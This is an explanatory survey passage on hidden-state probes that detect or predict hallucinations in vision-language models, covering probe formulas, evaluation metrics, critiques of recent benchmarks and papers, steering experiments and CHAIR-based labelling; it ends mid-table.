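# Hidden-state probes for detecting hallucination in vision-language models

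## What a probe reads and what counts as a hallucination

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes an image along with text and writes text about the image, such as a caption or an answer to a question. VLMs sometimes write things that the image does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a particular word or answer is hallucinated, using the numbers that the VLM computes while it processes the image and writes. Researchers train the probe on labeled examples and leave the VLM unchanged. The main advantage of a probe is that it adds very little computation, because the VLM has to compute those numbers anyway.

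The errors are common. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) had the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs from COCO, a collection in which people have labeled the objects in each picture. Counted once per caption, 1,232 of the objects it named were there and 431 were not. Half of the captions contained at least one invented object. The much newer Qwen3-VL-8B did little better, with an invented object in 46% of its captions even after Wang and Lai removed three known kinds of counting mistake. Its captions were, however, more than three times as long.

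### From the image to a hidden state

Most current VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) describes what passes between them. The vision encoder computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each of M image patches. The projector converts each of these into a vector of length d, the length the language model uses for words. The user's question consists of N tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which also becomes a vector of length d. The language model, usually called the decoder in this role, then receives the M image vectors and the N text vectors as one sequence.

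The decoder is a stack of L layers. Each layer makes two updates to the vector at each position in the sequence: an attention step adds information from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward step then adds a vector computed from the result. The output of layer l at position t is the hidden state h(l, t). LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, and each hidden state holds 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Each generated token therefore has its own L hidden states, which depend on the image, the question and everything written so far.

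To check the word "bottle", a probe can use either the hidden state at that word's position, which the model computes after picking the word, or the state one position earlier, from which the model picked it.

Researchers can recompute every hidden state after generation by feeding the image, the prompt and the finished text back through the model, a procedure known as forced decoding. They can therefore generate and label captions before extracting the vectors.

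In some models, however, the "visual" vectors carry some language information before the decoder processes them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* that InstructBLIP-7B uses the instruction to compute its image vectors, and that InternVL2-8B uses a pretrained language model to connect the vision side to the decoder.

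### Grounded, ungrounded and wrong

Text is grounded when the image supports it, which is a different standard from truth. If a photograph shows a closed refrigerator and the caption says there is milk inside, the caption may well be true, but it is not grounded because nothing in the picture supports it.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang et al., 2023) makes the same distinction for language models that write from a source document. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic hallucinations are neither supported nor contradicted by it. In the paper's example, the source says that a man can now buy his wife, whose name is Iran, a Nubian goat. A summary saying he can buy a goat in Iran is an intrinsic hallucination. A summary saying the Nubian goat is a British breed is correct, but it is still an extrinsic hallucination because the source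 doesn't say where the breed comes from. The paper's probes detected extrinsic hallucinations more easily than intrinsic ones at every layer.

Hallucinations about images are usually classified by what the text gets wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a man on a chair with a laptop and a blue cup beside him, and a model writes the caption "A man sits on a chair with a laptop and a cup beside him. A bottle and a book lie on the floor." The bottle and the book are object hallucinations because they are not in the image. If the caption called the cup red, that would be a wrong attribute, and if it said the laptop was under the chair, that would be a wrong relation. If the model were asked how many people are in the picture and replied "two", that would be a wrong answer.

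Most work on captions deals only with objects. Chen and colleagues chose objects because they offer the clearest ground truth. A script called CHAIR can match the object words in a caption against the COCO annotations. Each occurrence of an object word, called an object mention, is usually labelled separately, and the caption above has six. Work on question answering usually gives one label to the whole answer. Kogilathota and colleagues assembled a set of 10,000 questions labelled this way, of which 34.9% concern objects, 17.2% relations, 16.2% attributes and 31.7% something else.

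The whole-answer label covers more than visual hallucination. The 10,000 questions include 558 from a benchmark of mathematical reasoning over figures, and a model that reads a diagram correctly but miscalculates can get the same label as one that describes an object missing from the image. A probe trained on such labels predicts error in general, of which visual hallucination is one part, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of a probe trained on object mentions.

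### The simplest probe

The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one hidden state:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer and position, w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability of a hallucination.

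Training adjusts only w and b. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, these are 4,097 numbers, compared with about seven billion in the model, whose encoder, projector and decoder all stay frozen. Training looks for the values that make the known labels most probable by minimising the average loss over all the examples, where the loss is −log p for a hallucinated example and −log(1 − p) for a grounded one.

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, and training had arrived at w = (1.5, −2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.5. At the word "bottle" the model's hidden state is (0.8, −0.3, 0.4). Then

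w·h + b = 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82.

At the word "chair" the hidden state is (0.2, 0.9, 0.6), which gives

w·h + b = 0.3 − 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −1.7, and p = σ(−1.7) ≈ 0.15.

The probe flags "bottle" but not "chair". Suppose "chair" had been a hallucination, with label y = 1. One step of gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of (p − y)h from w, and the same multiple of (p − y) from b. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to about (1.52, −1.92, 0.55) and b to −0.42, and the probe's output for that hidden state rises from 0.15 to 0.18. Training repeats such updates over thousands of labelled examples.

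Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. If a probe works on new examples, the two classes differ along that direction. But the VLM may not use this difference, and the difference may be unrelated to the picture, because training will pick up anything that correlates with the labels, including how late in the caption a word appears.

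Papers throughout the field use variants of the formula. Wang and Lai apply it almost unchanged to the hidden state at the first token of each object mention. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), an entry in a competition to mark hallucinated spans of text, began with a linear classifier that gives each token of the response a separate probability for each type of hallucination.

### Where the method came from

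Linear probes began as a way to study neural networks, not to monitor them for errors as they ran. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear classifiers on the layers of neural networks to see what role each layer played, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth.

CH-Wang and colleagues used the idea to detect ungrounded text. They gave the language model Llama-2-13B three tasks with source material: summarising news articles, continuing a conversation from a given fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. They also added examples in which they had planted errors. Three annotators marked the hallucinated words in more than 15,000 texts, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators had marked it. They then trained a separate probe on the output of every attention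 step and every feed-forward step in the model. Besides the linear probe above, they tried a probe that takes a weighted average of all hidden states up to the current token, and ensembles that combine the probes of all layers.

The detectors were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain a hallucination, and recall is the share of hallucinated texts that the detector flags.

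| Detector | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe (averaging, all layers) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Expert human | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Probability of the text under the model | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Tuned random guessing | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Random guessing (bottom row) scores 0.79 on dialogue because 70% of those responses contain a hallucination, so the probe's 0.94 is less impressive than it seems. The probe's lead over the expert is also harder to interpret because it is widest on the news summaries, where the annotators agreed least among themselves (0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A probe trained on thousands of their decisions can learn their labeling habits as well as how to detect hallucinations. The expert had access to the same training data, but a person absorbs such habits less thoroughly. The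 probe's lead over text probability, 0.11 to 0.18, is a firmer result because both detectors are scored against the same labels.

The probes worked poorly on tasks other than the one they were trained on, and CH-Wang and colleagues left open whether a consistent hallucination signal exists.

They also fed the texts written by the 13-billion-parameter model through the 7- and 70-billion-parameter models from the same family, trained probes on those hidden states, and found no significant difference in detection. Since the probes worked just as well on models that did not write the text, they may simply be detecting a mismatch between the text and its source (an image, for a VLM), which any competent reader of both would notice. The paper's title suggests instead that the model knows it is dreaming.

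### Detectors that are not probes

Some detectors compute a score from the VLM's own signals with a fixed formula and no labelled training. The simplest score is the negative log-likelihood of the word the model wrote. If "chair" had probability 0.6, its score is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.5; if "bottle" had probability 0.05, its score is about 3.0, which makes it more suspect. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over alternative tokens at that point. Other scores use values from inside the model. One sums the attention from the word's position to the image patches, averages over the attention heads, and flips the sign so that low attention to the image gives a high score. Another, internal confidence, measures how strongly any single image patch predicts the word.

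Chen and colleagues tested seven such scores on six VLMs. The scores take little compute because they need neither a second model nor a second pass, but they can require tuning. Several require a choice of layers, and Chen and colleagues had to search for good settings when a method's inventors had not published any for the model being tested. A probe instead learns its weights from labelled examples or automatic substitutes for labels, so it can find patterns that nobody wrote down as a formula but may also overfit its training data.

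An outside checker is a second model that compares the finished text with the image, or compares several answers by the same VLM with each other. It works on any system because it needs no access to the first model's internals, but it requires running another large model or generating several answers. The checker gets only the text from the first model, whereas a probe can use any information in the hidden states about how confident the model was and what it based its answer on. The two approaches are easy to combine, and *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* used both a committee of judge models and probes of hidden states.

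Probes need open weights, because hidden states exist only on the machine that runs the model. A company that offers its model only through an interface may return token probabilities with the text, but these are enough only for the simplest scores. CH-Wang and colleagues warned in 2023 that probing would be impossible for outsiders if language models kept moving behind such interfaces. The VLMs that Kogilathota and colleagues probed range from 2.2 to 12 billion parameters, and the largest in Chen and colleagues' tests has 13 billion. Only the developers of the largest commercial systems can check whether the same signals exist there. The experiment with the sibling models suggests that an open VLM could re-read a caption that a closed one wrote, but those models were closely related and worked on text alone.

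### Scoring a detector

A probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a word is flagged. Two common measures of a probe's performance don't require a threshold because they depend only on how the probe ranks the examples. Suppose a probe scores the six mentions in the caption above as follows.

| Mention | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| bottle | 0.90 | hallucinated |
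| cup | 0.70 | grounded |
| book | 0.60 | hallucinated |
| chair | 0.40 | grounded |
| laptop | 0.20 | grounded |
| man | 0.10 | grounded |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random hallucinated mention scores higher than a random grounded one. Two hallucinated and four grounded mentions make eight pairs. The bottle scores higher than all four grounded mentions, and the book scores higher than the chair, the laptop and the man but lower than the cup. The hallucinated mention therefore scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. Random guessing gives about 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means grounded mentions tend to score higher than hallucinated ones.

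AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. The usual stepwise method goes down the list and averages the precision at each hallucinated mention. At the bottle, the only mention flagged so far is hallucinated, so precision is 1.00. At the book, two of the three flagged mentions are hallucinated, so precision is 0.67. The average is 0.83. Guessing would score 0.33, the share of all mentions that are hallucinated (two of six).

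When hallucinations are rarer, the AUPRC can fall even if the AUROC stays the same. If each grounded mention is replaced with ten copies that have the same score, the AUROC remains 0.875 because the proportion of correctly ranked pairs does not change. But ten cups now rank between the bottle and the book, so precision at the book drops to 2/12 and the AUPRC falls to 0.58. This drop matters to anyone who has to go through the false alarms.

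The ranking of detectors can depend on the metric. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report a higher AUROC for the attention score than for internal confidence (0.81 versus 0.79), but a lower AUPRC (0.52 versus 0.57). The AUPRC expected from random guessing equals the share of mentions that are hallucinated, which varies by model, from 0.15 for Gemma-4-E4B to 0.26 for InstructBLIP-7B. An AUPRC is therefore hard to interpret unless that share is reported with it.

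Plain accuracy is worse than either. In *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), more than 84% of the object mentions in the captions were correct, so a classifier that calls every mention correct is more than 84% accurate. On 100 mentions, 84 grounded and 16 hallucinated, that classifier has 84% accuracy but catches no hallucinations; its AUROC is 0.5 and its AUPRC is 0.16. A detector that catches 14 of the 16 hallucinations but raises 16 false alarms has a lower accuracy, 82%.

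The 16% figure depends on how one counts object mentions. Zohrabi and colleagues count every mention and observe that VLMs repeat real objects more often than invented ones. Chen and colleagues count only the first mention of each object and get 25% on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Precision, recall and F1 also depend on which class a paper treats as positive. Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector from attention patterns, confidence signals and the position and repetition of words. With "correct" as the positive class, they report a precision of 92.5%, a recall of 95.8% and an F1 of 94.1% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, but labelling every mention correct would already give an F1 of about 91%. Together with the reported accuracy of 90%, these figures imply that the detector catches about 60% of the hallucinated mentions and that about 74% of the mentions it flags are hallucinated, for an F1 near 67%. The AUROC of 0.935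 is the same whichever class is positive, because it compares the same pairs of correct and hallucinated mentions.

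## Predicting a hallucination before the answer begins

A pre-generation probe reads a VLM's hidden state after the model has processed the image and question but before it writes anything. The probe's usual input is the query-token state, the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. The model computes its first output token from this state, which can draw on the whole image and question through attention. *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that this state carries the image information relevant to the question. If a probe can estimate from it how likely the answer is to be wrong, a system can decline the question or pass it to a stronger model without first generating an answer.

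There is no answer to check at that point, so the probe estimates a risk. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), a study of text-only models, defines the risk as the total probability of all the wrong answers the model might give:

risk(x) = Σₐ p(a | x) · wrong(a)

Here x is the prompt, p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and wrong(a) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a photograph shows a blue cup, and a model asked for its colour answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30% of the time, so the risk is 0.3. A probe that outputs 0.3 is exactly right, but its score does not show which answer the model will give. If the model always picks the most probable token, the same prompt always produces the same answer, and the risk is either 0 or 1.

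### Predicted, represented or used

Accurate error prediction by a probe is not enough to show that the model knows it is about to make an error. That conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | A classifier can rank questions by risk from the hidden state | High scores on new questions like those the probe will meet |
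| Represented | The state carries the information that this image does not support an answer to this question | High scores when neither the question alone nor the image alone gives away the label |
| Used | That information affects what the model writes | Answers that change as expected when researchers change the state |

If a VLM is bad at counting, a probe could predict its errors well from the wording alone, by flagging every question that begins with "How many". To rule this out, researchers can ask the model the same question about two nearly identical images, only one of which shows the answer. They can also train one classifier on the question alone and another on the image alone. In a well-balanced test set, neither should do much better than guessing.

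A hidden state can contain information that has no effect on the answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a representation that predicts a label only as a candidate for intervention. It considers a measured change in the model's decisions more specific evidence of causal use than classification accuracy. Interventions also need a control, because shifting the state far enough in any direction can disturb the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which studies text-only models, compares every direction with a random one. It also compares its probe with the entropy of the first answer token. A probe that predicts no better than this entropy adds nothing to what the model's output already shows.

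### Classifiers on the first token

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The First to Know*, trained linear classifiers on the logits of the first output token. A logit is the raw score the model gives a vocabulary token before converting the scores to probabilities. LLaVA-1.5 computes 32,000 of them at each step. Each logit is a weighted sum of the last layer's normalised output values, so a linear classifier on the logits is also a linear classifier on that output. The first word is usually uninformative, often just "The".

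One task in Zhao and colleagues' study was to recognise unanswerable questions in VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. Some of these photographs do not show enough detail to answer the question. The training set had 20,523 image-question pairs and the test set had 4,319. Another task was to recognise deceptive questions, such as "What are the three cats doing?" about a picture of two cats. The benchmark for this, MAD-Bench, was not public, so the researchers rebuilt it by having GPT-4 write 1,000 deceptive and 1,000 normal questions. They used 100 of each for training and the rest for testing.

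On VizWiz, the classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 across seven VLMs when the prompt contained only the original question. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROCs were 0.90 on VizWiz and 0.97 on the deceptive questions. Zhao and colleagues also asked this model whether each question was answerable, or consistent with the image. Using the probability of "No" as the score gave lower AUROCs of 0.75 on VizWiz and 0.91 on the deceptive questions.

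Zhao and colleagues found that the classifiers became gradually worse when trained on the second, third and later tokens, but did well again on the marker that ends the answer. They suggest that the model "fools itself" and loses the information as it writes. A simpler explanation is that the logits at a later token mostly reflect the choice of the next word, while the states computed for the question remain available to attention. The recovery at the end marker fits this explanation better, since it shows that the model could still access the information.

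The most important result in the paper is a baseline that involves no language model. CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained to match pictures with their captions. Zhao and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on CLIP's vectors for the image, the question or both, and obtained these AUROCs:

| Input to the classifier | Unanswerable (VizWiz) | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
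| CLIP, image only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| CLIP, question only | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| CLIP, image and question | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-token logits | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A classifier given only the question scored 0.92, and its margin over guessing was about nine-tenths of LLaVA's. It should have been close to guessing, because a question about three cats is deceptive only if the picture shows some other number. GPT-4 wrote the deceptive and normal questions from different instructions, so the two sets probably differ in wording.

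Zhao and colleagues conclude that most of the information in LLaVA's logits comes from CLIP and that the datasets are biased. For the deceptive questions, only the second conclusion is convincing, because LLaVA uses CLIP's vision encoder but not its text encoder, and the image vectors alone scored 0.50. On VizWiz, the image-only score of 0.80 is weaker evidence of bias, because a photograph too blurred to show anything cannot support an answer to any question. A third task, recognising requests for harmful content, had the same weakness as the deceptive questions. CLIP's text vectors alone scored 0.96 on it, and Zhao and colleagues found that the harmful prompts often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace".

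The classifiers helped much less on object hallucination. POPE is a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a named object is in a picture. Its adversarial version asks about absent objects that often appear with the ones present. LLaVA's own answers were 83.7% accurate on that version. A classifier trained on questions about 1,000 images raised this to 85.3%, but one trained on questions about 100 images lowered it to 82.8%. Every POPE question has the same form, so a classifier can gain little from the wording.

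### HALP

The VizWiz and deceptive-question labels describe the question regardless of the model's reply. Kogilathota and colleagues instead had eight VLMs answer 10,000 questions, used GPT-4 to label each answer as hallucinated or not, and trained probes to predict those labels before generation. The questions come from six benchmarks: AMBER (3,926), HaloQuest (2,784), POPE (1,230), MME (885), HallusionBench (617) and MathVista (558). HaloQuest contains adversarial questions, and HallusionBench contains visual illusions. About two-thirds of all the questions have yes/no answers.

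A single pass over image and question supplies three kinds of input for the probes:

- The image features are the average of the vision encoder's patch vectors, taken before the projector.
- The image-token state is the decoder's hidden state at the last image position.
- The query-token state is the decoder's hidden state at the last position of the question.

Each probe is a three-layer perceptron, a small neural network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. Kogilathota and colleagues trained a separate probe for each combination of model, input and layer, using 80% of the questions for training and 20% for testing. They split the questions at random while keeping the proportions of error types the same in both sets. The AUROCs below are for probes that used decoder states from the last layer.

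| Model | Image features | Image token | Query token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.674 | 0.596 | 0.935 |
| Molmo-V1-7B | 0.683 | 0.687 | 0.919 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.915 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.903 |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.774 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.901 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.770 | 0.738 | 0.896 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.703 | 0.614 |
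| Average | 0.694 | 0.685 | 0.873 |

Kogilathota and colleagues give the query-token average as 0.8898 in their text, but the eight values in their table average 0.8733. FastVLM-7B lowers that average; the other seven models average 0.91. Kogilathota and colleagues offer no tested explanation for FastVLM-7B's lower value.

They attribute the query token's advantage to multimodal reasoning, meaning that the risk becomes visible once the model has combined the image with the question. Their comparison cannot establish this, because the query-token probe is also the only one with access to the question. The image comes before the question in the sequence, and attention carries information only forward, so the image features and the image-token state contain nothing about the question. A probe on the question without the image would show whether the question alone could explain the advantage,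 but the paper has none. In three of the models, the query-token probe already scores about 0.86 at the first decoder layer, where the model has had little chance to combine the image and the question. This favours the simpler explanation that the probe does better because it has access to the question.

### Recognising hard questions

The random split raises a related problem. Questions from all six benchmarks appear in both the training and the test set, so a probe can learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Suppose a model makes 5 errors on 100 easy questions and 50 errors on 100 hard ones, and a probe scores every easy question 0.05 and every hard one 0.5. Within each group the scores are all tied, so the probe can't separate errors from correct answers, and its AUROC is 0.5. When the groups are pooled, the AUROC rises to 0.78 because the 50 errors on hard questions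 score higher than all 95 correct answers to easy ones.

Scores for each type of question reduce this effect because they compare similar questions with one another. Kogilathota and colleagues report them as averages over the eight models:

| Error type | Hallucination rate | Query-token AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 7.9% | 0.878 |
| Other | 13.5% | 0.827 |
| Attributes | 11.9% | 0.804 |
| Relations | 6.1% | 0.708 |

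The scores for the four question types average 0.804, compared with 0.873 when the questions are pooled. Some of the pooled score therefore probably comes from ranking one type above another. Even 0.804 may be too high, because "Other" is a broad type that includes calculation, celebrity recognition, text reading and unanswerable questions, and a probe could rank these against each other too.

The table's object and attribute rows may be swapped, since Kogilathota and colleagues count 3,493 object questions and 1,622 attribute questions in one place and the reverse in another. The relation score is based on very few errors, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B hallucinated on only 0.87% of the relation questions, or about three if the test set holds one-fifth of them.

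The results by subject vary more. The query-token AUROC is 0.863 for attribute recognition, 0.819 for mathematics, 0.694 for knowledge and identity (such as recognising celebrities and landmarks) and 0.456 for questions about time and video. The models hallucinated on 47% of the time and video questions, more than twice the rate of any other subject. A probe that gave all of these questions a high score would improve its pooled AUROC, but would rank them against each other no better than chance. The AUROC of 0.456 is consistent with this, although a one-fifth test set would contain only about 34 of the 170 such questions, too few to distinguish 0.456 from 0.5.

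Based on the published counts and rates, ranking all 10,000 questions only by their subject's average hallucination rate would produce an AUROC of roughly 0.64. That is far below 0.873, so recognizing the subject in this crude way cannot explain the whole result. But a probe could also use the benchmark, the answer format and the exact wording, and Kogilathota and colleagues do not give hallucination rates for those.

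A better test would split the data by benchmark, training the probe on five and testing it on the sixth, for each of the six in turn. If the AUROC on the unseen benchmarks stayed near 0.87, the probe would be detecting something that hallucinations from different sources share. If it fell towards 0.5, the original score would depend on features of the particular benchmarks. Those features could be wording, or a real signal of hallucination that differs between visual illusions and mathematics. Scoring the existing probes on each benchmark separately would help distinguish these explanations, because a probe that only identifies the benchmark would score about 0.5.

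Work on text-only models gives a reason to expect some drop. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) compares trained classifiers with a simple direction, the difference between the average states of two classes. The strongest classifier was slightly better on the dataset it had been trained on, so a random split of that dataset would have favoured it, but the simple direction worked better across datasets.

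Questions about the same image should also stay together when the data is split. POPE has six questions about each image, and a random split by question can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Kogilathota and colleagues do not describe a step to prevent this.

### Declining to answer

A probe that partly recognises hard kinds of question can still be useful for refusing them, as long as the mix of questions stays the same. Kogilathota and colleagues calculated the effect of such refusals using their query-token probes. For each model, they tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the highest F1. At those thresholds, the probes for seven of the eight models caught 57% to 80% of the hallucinations, and 49% to 57% of the questions they flagged would have led to one. For the eighth model, FastVLM, the figures were 25% and 15%.

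Molmo had the highest recall, 80.1%, with a precision of 54.2%. If it received 1,000 questions and would hallucinate on 125 of them, which is close to its actual rate, the system would decline about 185 questions. Of these, 100 would have led to hallucinations and 85 to acceptable answers. About 25 of the 815 answers it gave would still contain hallucinations, so the rate among delivered answers would fall from 12.5% to about 3%.

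These figures are somewhat optimistic because Kogilathota and colleagues chose each threshold on the same test questions they used to evaluate it. The probe took 10 to 15 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, less than 1% of the time needed to generate 100 tokens.

### Removing the shortcuts

Two benchmarks come closer to testing whether the hidden state represents missing evidence. Both use unanswerable questions, so any definite answer is ungrounded.

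He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, first measured how accurately a classifier could identify unanswerable questions in existing benchmarks from the question or the image alone. They fed only the questions to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained a small classifier on the hidden state at the last prompt position, which the HALP probes also use. This classifier was 90% accurate on MM-UPD, a benchmark for unanswerable visual questions. On one part of another benchmark, TUBench, a classifier given only the image was more than 99% accurate, because the benchmark's makers had created unanswerable questions by blanking out table cells.

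He and Chen built their own benchmark, VAD-R, from 30,386 generated questions about unedited photographs. They removed questions whose answerability a classifier could predict from the question alone, then used a second model to check the remaining unanswerable questions against the images. This left 926 unanswerable questions, which they paired with 926 answerable ones. On the final set, classifiers given only the question or only the image were each about 48% accurate, slightly worse than guessing.

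They then computed a direction d in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from the average state for unanswerable questions to the average state for answerable ones, and scored each new state h by

s = (h − c) · d

where c is the midpoint between the two averages. A positive s puts the question on the answerable side and a negative s on the unanswerable side, so −s can serve as the risk score. He and Chen computed d from prompts that asked the model to judge whether a question was answerable, and applied it to states from prompts that simply asked the question. The AUROC was 0.90 on the development set. Since neither the question nor the image gave away the label alone, this is much stronger evidence of representation than a high score on pooled benchmarks.

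The models rarely acted on this information. On average, eight open VLMs declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions when asked them directly, but identified 78.0% of them when asked whether each question was answerable. Asking for this judgment also made them more cautious, and they wrongly rejected 23% of the answerable questions.

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, controlled for the question's wording more directly. They used a physics simulator to make pairs of videos that share the same question. For example, a ball's path is visible in one video, and an opaque wall hides the outcome in the other. They also made pairs in which the video stays the same and the question changes. Linear probes on Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on one set of scenes and tested on another, separated answerable from unanswerable cases with an AUROC of up to 0.91. That figure is the best of several,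 and they chose the best layer using the test labels. A probe could also learn to recognise the wall, but this is less likely to be the full explanation because the probes transferred to scenes with no wall, where the video stops early.

### Changing the hidden state

To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers change the hidden state during generation, usually by adding a multiple of a direction v:

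h′ = h + αv

This is called steering, and α sets its strength and sign. Pramono and colleagues steered Qwen3-VL-8B at a single layer along the direction that separates answerable from unanswerable videos. The model declined more or fewer questions depending on the sign of α. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour, even though the model declined only 28% of the unanswerable cases without steering. Directions from the videos with hidden outcomes also worked on other kinds of scene, but those from videos of chaotic motion did not.

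He and Chen trained a model to align its states during direct answering with its states when judging answerability, as measured along their direction, but its behaviour hardly improved. Training the model to first write a token that commits it to answering or declining worked better, raising the share of correct decisions from 57% to 86% in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The information was available, but shifting the state along the direction did not make the model use it to decide whether to answer.

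Both of those experiments concern declining to answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested object hallucination more directly in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, using the adversarial questions from POPE. They trained logistic regression probes on individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step, and subtracted the probes' directions from the heads' outputs. This reduced hallucination in every model they tried it on. Removing the difference between the average hallucinated and average correct states, a common alternative to a trained probe, did not reduce hallucination on the held-out questions.

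Liu and colleagues got better results by weakening whole components instead of single directions. They replaced the visual information with noise, restored the output of one attention or feed-forward step at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved back toward the original. Some components had a larger effect on hallucinated answers than on correct ones. Multiplying the outputs of those components by a factor such as 0.25 or 0.5 reduced hallucination by 40% to 76% across five VLMs and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The 40% reduction was in LLaVA-v1.6, where the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.0% on a test set of 400 questions, a difference of at most eight answers. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen components tended to increase hallucination slightly.

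The probe direction thus has some causal effect on object hallucination, but it captures only part of the process. In the components that Liu and colleagues examined, the most important direction accounted for 45% to 69% of the variance in the hallucination signal. The result could also reflect a general shift toward answering "no". A hallucination on POPE is a "yes" about an absent object, so any direction that makes the model say "no" more often will reduce the measured rate. The random control does not rule this out for the probe direction because it tests the scaling of components.

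Other steering results show that a direction may not represent what its label suggests. *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026) reports steering InternVL2-8B along a direction that separates matching from mismatched image-text pairs. Strengthening the signal raised "inconclusive" answers from 8.5% to 16.9%, but never made the model answer that the image contradicts the text, as would be expected if it had recognised the mismatch and withheld it. This suggests that the direction carries uncertainty. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) found that the prompt format can matter too, for the direction of a probe that predicts when a web agent will name a nonexistent page element.

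Even successful steering does not show that the information came from the picture. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another. The model was right 59% of the time, while a probe could read the correct answer from its hidden states with 94% accuracy. Amplifying the signal raised the model's accuracy to 79%. The same amplification improved accuracy by 21 points with the original photograph and by 19 points when a plain grey image replaced it. The signal was mostly a tendency to answer "above", and it affected the model's answers regardless of the image.

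## Labelling activations as grounded or hallucinated

A probe can learn systematic errors in the labels for hidden states, and reproducing those errors will raise its score on a test set that contains them too. The cheapest labels come from a script that reads existing annotations, and the most expensive come from people who mark text by hand. These sources use different definitions of hallucination.

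### Matching words against COCO

CHAIR costs almost nothing to run, because the COCO annotations, which cover 80 kinds of object, already exist. Wang and Lai give a caption that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for one of the COCO photographs. It describes a woman who sits at a dining table in a restaurant and talks on her cell phone. Other people sit or stand nearby, chairs surround the table, cups and bottles stand on it, and a handbag lies on the floor. Labelling its object mentions takes four steps:

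1. The script finds the object words. It reduces each word to its dictionary form, so "chairs" becomes "chair", and treats pairs such as "cell phone" as one name.
2. It maps synonyms to COCO's categories. "Woman" and "people" both become "person", while "restaurant" and "shirt" match no category and drop out.
3. It compares the categories with the annotations for this photograph, which are bottle, cell phone, chair, cup, dining table and person. The handbag is missing from them, so it counts as hallucinated.
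4. The researchers keep the first mention of each category, so "people" gets no label of its own after "woman".

This leaves seven labelled mentions, one of them hallucinated. Dropping repeats raises the hallucination rate. In Wang and Lai's 500 captions generated by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate is 26% for first mentions but 14% in CHAIR's own count, which includes repeats.

The script matches words without regard to the sentence around them. It counts the colour in "an orange cat" as the fruit. It reduces "seated" to "seat", which it counts as a chair, and "tied" to "tie". It also counts a dog in a caption that says there is no dog. Wang and Lai wrote rules to remove these miscounts and applied them to captions that four VLMs wrote for the same 500 photographs.

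| Model | Official hallucinations | Miscounts | Colour "orange" | Verb forms | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 431 | 9 (2%) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 214 | 51 (24%) | 26 | 24 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 440 | 127 (29%) | 80 | 44 | 2 |
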